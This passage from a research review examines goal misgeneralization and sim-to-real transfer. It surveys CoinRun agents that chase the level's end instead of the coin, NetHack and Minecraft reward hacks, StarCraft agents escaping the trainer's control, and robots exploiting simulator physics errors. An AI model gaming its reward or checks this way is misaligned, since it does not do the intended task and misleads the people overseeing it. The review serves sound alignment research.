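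Such separation matters because training on one kind of picture may not determine behaviour on the other. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if real pictures lie entirely outside the range of the synthetic ones, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic pictures and almost always wrong on real ones. They also trained such a classifier, using synthetic pictures with correct labels and real pictures with inverted labels. It misclassified 99.25% of the real pictures but at most 0.5% of the synthetic ones, and no test on synthetic pictures could have revealed the problem.

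Odunlami and colleagues used ordinary training on synthetic pictures alone for 90 network designs. The designs that made fewer mistakes on synthetic pictures also tended to make fewer on photographs. For one picture generator, a linear fit to the synthetic error rates explained 92% of the variation in the real ones. The researchers attribute this to the networks' inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. This fits the view that shared concepts come partly from the learner.

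They also prove a guarantee for classifiers whose output changes slowly. Suppose a classifier's score f is positive for one class and negative for the other, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between pictures. Let f* be the true log-odds of the classes, which change by at most L*. If the classifier is right about a synthetic picture x, it must also be right about every picture within a distance of

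$$r(x) = \min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L}, \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right)$$

because neither the score nor the truth can change sign any closer than that. With a score of 6, L = 2, true log-odds of 4 and L* = 1, the protected distance is 3. With a score of only 0.2 it is 0.1. The extra error on real pictures is at most the share of them that lie outside all these protected regions. An agent that confidently recognises a broken simulated crate is therefore safer than one that only just gets it right.

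The direction of the reality gap matters as well as its size. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the training data away from the real data. When they moved it along the boundary between the two classes, typical errors stayed well below chance level. When they moved it across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data and errors rose to chance. A simulator with the wrong lighting is like the first case if it still shows both intact and broken crates, while one in which crates hardly ever break is like the second.

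### Robots that learn from both worlds

Robot researchers now often train one policy on both simulated and real data, which is called co-training. Most of these policies learn by imitating a few demonstrations from people steering the real robot and many more that software generates in a simulator. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues had a robot push a T-shaped block into position. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), Lei, Liu and colleagues used three harder tasks, two of them with mugs. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), Liu, Kim and colleagues had a robot hand pick objects off a moving belt and sort them by colour.

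The policies in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the warehouse agent. They started from large pre-trained models that turn pictures and an instruction into movements. After some imitation learning, they learned by trial and error in the simulator, while a second term in the training objective penalised them for departing from real demonstrations.

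| Work | Task on the real robot | Success with real data alone | Success with simulated data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Pushing, 10 real demonstrations | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wei and colleagues | Pushing, 50 real demonstrations | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Lei and colleagues | Three tasks, best method | 25 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | Sorting from a belt | 26 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
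| Shi, Chen and colleagues | Four tabletop tasks, OpenVLA model | 9% | 64% |
| Shi, Chen and colleagues | Four tabletop tasks, π0.5 model | 27% | 66% |

The result from Lei and colleagues uses the best mixture of data for each task, which somewhat overstates the gains. The gains are still too large and consistent to be due to chance. For the sorting task, the 95% intervals are roughly 39–65% without simulation and 74–93% with it.

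Simulated data still could not fully replace real data. Wei and colleagues found that performance dropped almost abruptly as the share of real data approached zero. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) got their best result on one task, 95% success, with 99% simulated data, but success fell to as low as 60% when they raised that share further. The warehouse agent sees no real crates in training, so its share of real data is zero.

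### Shared features that still reveal their origin

Lei and colleagues tested whether the policies encoded simulated and real scenes similarly. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of internal features, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. In most settings, smaller distances correlated with higher success, with correlations of about 0.6–0.8. When the team pushed the features apart in an experiment with two simulators, average success fell from 52% to 47%, so shared features seem to contribute to success.

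Yet a small classifier could distinguish simulated scenes from real ones almost without error using the same features. Wei and colleagues found the same in their policies. Their probes were 100% accurate on the features that encode the observation and 74–93% accurate at the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a reason to expect this, although none of the robotics papers makes the connection. If any patch of a picture is enough to tell whether the picture was rendered or photographed, that distinction satisfies redundancy over the mixed data. Any latent variable that fully explains how the patches are related must therefore determine it. So a good model of both worlds has to include how they differ as well as what they share.

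The difference is also useful to the policy. Lei and colleagues analysed diffusion policies, which start with a random movement and refine it step by step. At each step, an ideal policy of this kind averages what the real and the simulated data recommend, and the weight on the real data is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}}{w\,p_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}}$$

Here w is the weight of real data in training, and each p measures how densely that dataset covers scenes and movements similar to the present one in the network's own features. Suppose w is 0.1. If the network encodes the two worlds so differently that no simulated scene is close to the present one, p_sim is near 0, the policy's weight on the real movement is near 1, and the policy gains nothing from simulation. If the network encodes them identically and the two densities are equal, that weight is 0.1, and the policy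 mostly makes the simulated movement even where real physics requires a different one. Useful policies lie between these extremes. For example, the weight is 0.5 when real examples nearby are nine times as dense as simulated ones.

Wei and colleagues confirmed part of this with two simulators, one standing in for reality. Making the two look identical helped when their physics was the same but lowered success when it differed. In the second case, adding an explicit label for the simulator in use restored success. Similarly, Lei and colleagues found that the link between shared features and success could turn negative when only the physics differed.

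A policy that can distinguish simulation from the real world can also behave differently in each, as these policies did. On the real robot, most of the movements that Wei and colleagues analysed were closest to real demonstrations, although the training data contained ten times as many simulated ones. The policy seemed to fall back on simulated movements where real examples were missing. Liu and colleagues saw one robot approach an object the way a person would, miss it, and then chase it along the belt with the fast, direct motion typical of their simulated data. Another policy, trained with only ten real demonstrations and a poorly matched simulator, picked up an object with a two-finger pinch it had learned in simulation and did not release it. Liu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations of a possible mechanism, not proof of it.

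*VLaRL* (2026) reports that a vision-language model pre-trained on real images can still encode simulated and real views of similar situations differently. The method learns a map from simulated features to real ones, trains a corrective policy in the simulator on the mapped features, and then runs that policy on real features without the map. The two sets of features have enough in common for such a map to be worth learning, but pre-training alone doesn't align them.

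None of this shows which concepts are involved. Lei and colleagues state that they studied how the representations relate to each other, not what they represent. A policy could encode real and simulated mugs similarly because it has a concept of a mug, or because it tracks a handle-shaped edge that both have.

### Domain randomisation and what success leaves open

Developers who have little real data can instead vary the simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes two kinds of domain randomisation. Visual randomisation changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as mass and friction. Developers then train a policy to maximise its average discounted reward across many versions of the simulated world. They hope that reality will fall within the range of these versions, or close enough to it,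 and that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with reality. In Liu and David's example, OpenAI trained a robotic hand on simulated objects of varying size, mass and friction, and its skills then transferred to a physical hand.

Variation in simulation helps only if it covers the differences from reality that matter. Shi, Chen and colleagues trained a policy with 21 tabletop textures and 21 backgrounds (441 combinations), and it succeeded in only 11% of real attempts to pick up and place an object. Their own method succeeded in 81%, but it also had real demonstrations. Liu and colleagues calibrated their simulator to the real cameras, robot and objects, which raised success by an average of 18 percentage points. Making the simulated movements more human-like added 10 points.

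Domain randomisation can also rule out some unintended goals, such as tracking the left shelf instead of fragility, but developers can vary only what they think to vary. Suppose they randomise the light, the colour of the wood, the weight of the crates and the grip of the floor across a thousand simulated warehouses, but the simulator always draws a scuff exactly when the damage number rises. An agent that protects crates and an agent that keeps scuffs out of view will then earn the same reward in every warehouse.

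Both agents may then transfer very well. If each carries 95 of 100 real crates across the warehouse intact, then gripping, steering and braking have carried over, along with enough perception to guide them. But we can't tell from the success rate whether an agent was trying to deliver intact crates or clean-looking ones, because careful handling serves both goals. The success rates in the table have the same limit. An object in the right bin counts as a success whatever the policy was tracking, and a policy that learned by imitation may have no goal beyond copying the demonstrated movements.

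The robot that chased its object along the belt seems to have been pursuing a goal, since it tried a second method when the first failed. But the simulated data contained fast, direct movements of this kind, so the robot may have been copying a recovery without having a goal. For the warehouse agent, a more informative test would be a sound crate with dirt that looks like a scuff, or a split board covered with fresh paint.

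## Experiments on which feature of a simulated world a goal attaches to

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers have to build a situation in which the candidate goals call for different actions. This is easy in video games, where they can move one object and leave everything else alone. The results show which goal an agent learned, but they are only indirect evidence of what it would do in reality, because the test levels are simulated too.

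### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The team then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

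An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) therefore compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with a program that blindly moved and jumped to the right. Over 50,000 levels with moved coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the blind program 55.50%. Chance can't explain the gap over so many levels, but the trained agent's better survival probably can. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Langosco's team, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

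Langosco and colleagues also examined their network's two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. Instead, the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. The same reward had trained both, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

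### Two natural concepts and one reward

A coin is a good abstraction because it is a compact object that keeps its shape and colour as it crosses the screen. The right-hand end of a level seems equally good, because it summarises how far the character still has to go, and almost any learner that moves through space would need something like it. Both have obvious counterparts in reality. The two always coincide in training, like the fragile crates and the left shelf, so we can't use naturalness to predict which one the goal will attach to.

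A defender could say that naturalness comes in degrees and that goals attach to the most natural candidate. On this view, CoinRun shows that direction is more natural than coins. That may be true, but nobody can use it to predict an agent's goal without a way to measure naturalness before training.

Langosco and colleagues instead point to the learner's inductive biases. They expect an agent to pick up a stand-in goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. Running right is simple because it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

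Their Keys and Chests game illustrates frequent feedback. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys already collected. That display is an artefact of the simulator, so an agent with this goal in a real building would have no such pictures to chase, but it would probably still hoard keys.

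None of this contradicts the transfer prediction as stated. The CoinRun agent's goal carried over to the new levels very well, and an agent with the same goal in a real corridor would presumably head for the far end. It would be a mistake to infer that the agent's goal was to collect coins just because it was rewarded for collecting them.

### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher percentages helped more. At 2%, agents had only a tiny incentive to pursue the coin instead of running right. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of moved coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it loses its reward in only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of training levels.

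Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar improvement by spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. This result is among the more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis because, once position was no longer a good enough guide, the agent used something like the concept of a coin, even far outside its training range.

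Other stand-in goals are harder to remove. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese the agent had to find was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When the team varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how rare the exceptions can be before training fails to correct the agent. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the stand-in goal there can reduce reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the stand-in goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the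 best possible average. The theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, training can produce this agent. Whether it does depends on the learner's biases.

Their remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

V is the average discounted reward that a policy earns in the level. Minimax-regret training is meant to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In practice, a second program keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret seems high, and the agent trains on those.

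Suppose 1% of simulated warehouses contain dirty crates, and an agent that protects only the crates' appearance loses all its reward in them. Its average loss is 0.01, which ordinary training may never correct. But its regret in those warehouses is 1, so the second program will keep choosing them until the agent learns not to treat dirt as damage. A second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible average, whatever mix of the simulator's levels it later meets. This version assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its level.

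The team tested the idea in three maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the levels. In two of the games, one with cheese that usually lay in a corner and the other a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner game at 1%. The best of them also made random edits to existing levels and used the highest reward possible in each level. It performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

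Developers rarely know the highest possible reward, so a realistic method has to estimate it from the best result so far. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was too low for levels with few chests, because an agent seldom does well in them by chance. The method therefore underestimated how much reward the agent was missing, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when they had no distinguishing levels to start from, unless their edits could create some. Like domain randomisation, they can't separate scuffs from damage if the simulator always draws the two together.

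Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. A warehouse simulator with dirty crates would meet this assumption if it kept rewarding the agent according to the stored number. Training by regret could then separate damage from scuffs, but not from the stored number.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

When the candidate goals never conflict in training, which one the learner adopts must depend on something about the learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a new place in a maze each time. When they then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

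Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that an agent's preference can depend on which part of the colour data it uses to detect its goal. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels. When the agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. An agent that had learned to look for its goal in the red grid would hardly notice a green line, while one that used the green grid would detect it easily.

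With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and a red line. The apparent preference for yellow was therefore partly a by-product of the grid that the network happened to use. Brightness in the green grid is a product of how computers store pictures and is hardly a natural abstraction, yet the agents' goals attached to it even though "yellow" and "line" were both available. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that real images rarely contain such pure colours, and that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything more meaningful.

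Exceptions were rare. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Developers who train a single warehouse agent would not know whether it was one of the exceptions.

### What 108 maze agents preferred

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for rules behind such preferences. Their agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 cells towards an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second object, which was red or black. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage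 of training and 96 with two.

For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent into 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

No agent had ever had to rank objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using a formula from chess ratings:

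$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

An object with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one with a lead of 400 should win 91%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is an average over 298 agents, including 190 others that trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, so it is reasonable to describe them as goals, but a stable visual reaction to certain features could produce the same consistency.

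Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent that learned to reach a red cross mainly went for crosses, but the one that learned to reach a red diamond mainly went for red things.

Agents kept valuing features of their earlier goals. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent also learned to value the new feature less. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more during the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences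 considerably.

The warehouse agent could therefore learn a goal from a crude simulator early in training and keep it even after later training in a better simulator. A good goal learned early might last just as well.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, that stand for what the agent has come to value. An object's value to the agent is φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros and S is a table that is the same for all agents. The agent is more likely to go for an object with a higher value.

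The method then simulates training by adjusting w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. The adjustments shrink as the goal's value approaches a set level. A second stage starts with the final w from the first. Early goals persist in this model because the second stage changes w only as much as the new goal requires. If the new goal shares a feature with the old one, the new goal already has some value, so its other feature gains less.

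If w starts at zero and training runs to the end, the value of another object φ′ as a fraction of the value of the training goal φ is

$$\frac{\varphi' \cdot SS^\top \varphi}{\varphi \cdot SS^\top \varphi}$$

The matrix SSᵀ measures how similar the features are for this kind of network. The fractions below follow from Brown and Young's fitted values for the matrix, although their fitted starting point for w is slightly below zero.

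| Training goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.63 | Red ring: 0.25 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.42 | Red ring: 0.47 |

The model thus reproduces the exception. Crosses are so prominent to the network that shape determines the result in the first case, while colour narrowly outweighs shape in the second.

Across all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs with a clear favourite, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored how often the agent reached neither. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model. The model did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.153 from the agents' real choices, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.207, and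 one that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.155, so order matters less overall than the individual cases suggest.

The method needs data from many similar agents, and S describes only one network design in one kind of maze. Each agent also had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed can matter a great deal. The general patterns are therefore more trustworthy than any single agent's preferences. Even so, the study suggests that training many agents, measuring which features their goals attach to, and extrapolating is a practical way to predict which goal will transfer. This procedure does not require the features to be natural abstractions.

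### Varied levels and readable features

Variety might also help at an earlier stage, by giving the agent suitable concepts. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a CoinRun network and found features in one layer that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

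Hilton and colleagues proposed a diversity hypothesis, that features people can understand tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training varies enough at that level. CoinRun rearranges its objects in every game level, and the features people could understand represented objects. But the game draws those objects in only a few ways, and the network's lower-level features seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns.

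Hilton and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the number of training levels. With 100 levels, agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features to be understandable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The share of understandable features didn't rise steadily, and was only 14% with 1,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which network they were rating. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven", and the later experiments with moved coins don't settle it because they mainly measured behaviour.

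Those experiments do show that a readable feature isn't enough. Members of Langosco's team put Hilton and colleagues' published network into levels with moved coins, and it also ran on to the end unless it hit the coin by chance. The layout varied between training levels, which probably helped the network to recognise coins. But the coin was always at the end, so nothing tied the agent's goal to the coin itself. The coin feature may also have depended on location. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, briefly raised the network's estimate of success from 95% to 98%.

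### Whether richer agents would differ

In these games, the variety of the levels and the biases of the learner determined which goal the agents learned, whereas an optimist might have expected naturalness to determine it. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the agents were too simple to test the idea. The CoinRun agents saw 64-by-64-pixel images and had no memory, and Hilton and colleagues note that small patterns of pixels are enough to solve the game. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners that have to model much of a complicated world with limited resources. An agent that has only learned to keep moving right may have no concept for a goal to attach to.

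This reply is fair for the actor that ran through the wall and for agents that searched one colour grid, but it works less well for the network with a coin feature. A richer world model also adds things the goal could attach to, such as customer complaints or the simulator's bookkeeping.

Still, an agent that already has a concept of damage before it receives any reward might find that concept easiest to use, as Wentworth suggested for human values. Brown and Young's results fit this only loosely, because their first stage of training also used reward. They show that early goals last, but not whether early concepts attract later goals.

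Armstrong and colleagues' experiment is more directly encouraging. Their company's algorithm, ACE, compared images from the original CoinRun levels, labelled by whether they had earned reward, with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical picture for each. After further training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the blind program.

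The algorithm is proprietary, and CoinRun offers few candidates. But a person could recognise the candidates at a glance, which is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to hope for. Naturalness may have kept the list short, and the person's choice then supplied the one bit of information missing from training. To use the same method in a warehouse, developers would need images that show scuffs without damage or damage without scuffs.

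## Case reports of simulators whose physics or rules differ from reality

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, they already knew which regularity might mislead their agents. Developers often know less about their own simulators, and discover a simulator artefact only when an agent starts to use it. A simulator artefact is a feature of a simulated world that reality lacks or has only in a different form. Some artefacts are additions, such as score counters, resets and the ends of episodes. Others distort real things, such as contact, friction and the passage of time. Artefacts also arise when a simulator leaves something out, such as rare failures or the wear that would eventually break a gripper.

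Many of the best-known cases appear in two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by repeated selection. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Researchers pass on such stories because they are surprising, so the collections show what can happen but not how often it does.

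### Additions: scores, resets and the edge of the map

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, expecting it to race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

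In two other games, agents could earn the reward without doing what the reward check was meant to detect. An agent in the dungeon game NetHack had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level, by killing and eating a yellow mold that made it hallucinate. The game then displayed every monster as a different, randomly changing monster, and the check counted a success whenever one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. In Minecraft, an agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close its inventory at the right moment. The item then appeared in the inventory and earned the reward, although the agent had not made it and could not use it.

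The edge of a simulated world can also be an artefact. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents learning to fight small battles in StarCraft II. Their rewards rose, so the team thought training was going well, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently. Real battlefields have no such edge, but some real robots hand control to a human operator when they get lost, so a habit of getting lost on purpose could transfer.

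Simulators for walking robots commonly end a trial when the torso drops below a set height, then put the robot back on its feet. This saves computing time, but it leaves out what happens after a fall. Batra and colleagues removed the height limit while searching for varied ways to walk. Their simulated humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

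The end of an episode can even become the best thing available. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies inside networks that predict a robot's next state. Each predicted step brought a reward for walking, minus a penalty when the network's several predictions disagreed. If the reward is a and the penalty is b, an episode of T steps earns

$$T(a-b)$$

When b is larger than a, the total reward is negative, so the shortest episode gets the highest reward. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, for example, 200 steps give −60 and one step gives −0.3. In one of Singh's simulators, the episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training. On a real robot, there is no episode for a policy like this to end.

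### Distortions: contact, force and time

OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At first the playing area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

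Later strategies relied on errors in the physics. The seekers pushed a box up to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A person standing on a box can't push it along like this. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

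One project evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Selection for speed favoured creatures of only a few cells. Because their time steps were so long, these creatures sank into the floor between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed them back up, which Lehman and colleagues report made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

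A simplified calculation shows where the energy came from. Suppose the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, and a cell of mass m reaches it at speed v. If the simulator doesn't check for contact until a full time step Δt later, the cell is already at a depth of vΔt. The energy in the spring, compared with the cell's energy of motion, is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k(v\Delta t)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{k\,\Delta t^2}{m}$$

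With m = 0.1 kg and k = 10,000 newtons per metre, the ratio is 0.1 for a one-millisecond step and 10 for a ten-millisecond step. The simulator adds this energy to what the cell already had, so with the ten-millisecond step the cell can leave the floor with about eleven times the energy it had when it hit. A real floor would return no more energy than it received.

Karl Sims had run into similar problems in the 1990s. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in calculating their movement built up and drove them through the water. Some of his jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, Robert Feldt's evolved brakes produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly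 gentle stop.

A learned simulator can contain errors that nobody programmed into it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this copy to survive as long as possible. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear.

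This was possible because the controller received the copy's internal state as well as its predicted pictures. Ha and Schmidhuber, in a passage that Dharna and colleagues reprint, compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore search for movements that pushed the copy into states where its predictions were wrong. In the original game, the monsters would have kept firing despite these movements.

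### Omissions: a simulator that had never seen a fall

A simulator might omit wear, for example. Suppose a gripper holds a 100-newton crate between two fingers, and the friction coefficient of its pads is 0.6. Each finger must press with at least 100/(2 × 0.6), or about 83 newtons. An agent trained to squeeze no harder than necessary might settle on 90. If wear reduces the coefficient of the real pads to 0.5, each finger needs 100 newtons, so the crate slips even if the agent has exactly the right goal.

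Rare failures are harder to notice, because a recording of good performance contains none. Singh audited the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The developers had released 10,000 rows of data, covering 200 seconds of trotting. No row recorded a fall, and only one recorded a thigh touching the ground. The simulator uses a network to predict when an episode ends, so during training inside the simulator, a fall happens only if this network predicts one. The released data gave the network no examples of falls to learn from.

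Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained it on the released data and then trained policies inside it. To test the policies, Singh built a conventional physics model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo. Policies trained in simulators with a single prediction network fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside those simulators, or about one episode. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model, so the falls can't be explained by that model being unusually hard to walk in.

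The failing policies had scored higher in training than one that sometimes walked. They scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 inside the rebuilt simulators, while a policy trained in the developers' released version scored 2.07 and fell in 10% of its physics episodes. The failing policies' predicted states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy. Singh concludes that the policies found regions where the simulator's errors raised their scores.

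The audit compared a learned simulator with a hand-built one, not with a real robot. It is still strong evidence about omissions, because the learned simulator was accurate on recordings it had not seen but failed on the event that mattered most.

Optimisation in the real world can also exploit things that a simulator would leave out. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a physical circuit that was supposed to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly by working as a radio. Its wiring picked up signals from nearby computers, and these signals were stable enough over each two-millisecond test to score well. An agent moved from a simulator to the real world may similarly find shortcuts that were not available in the simulator.

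### Whether video models learn physics

Developers are starting to use video models as simulators for robots. According to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), such a model can predict both the result of an action and the reward for it. Any mistake the model makes about physics then becomes part of the world in which the agent learns.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, tested 11 video models with pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a box sits just short of the point where it would fall off a table in one picture, and just past that point in the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it continued both pictures correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 18.3%, with 31.3% on real scenes and 5.3% on simulated ones, which no other model beat on the simulated scenes.

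The models scored below chance mainly because they showed the same outcome for both pictures in 89% of the simulated pairs with clear outcomes, so at least one of the two videos had to be wrong. They changed their prediction about as often for a harmless shift as for an equally large shift that crossed the tipping point.

The pictures contained the necessary information. A model that answered in words got 87.3% of the real pairs right, and an AI agent that wrote code to measure distances in the picture got 93.3%. When Luo and colleagues told the best video model what should happen, its score over all pairs rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right outcome but failed to predict it unaided. Whether an object has enough support seems a good candidate for a natural abstraction, yet training to produce realistic video didn't reliably make these models use it.

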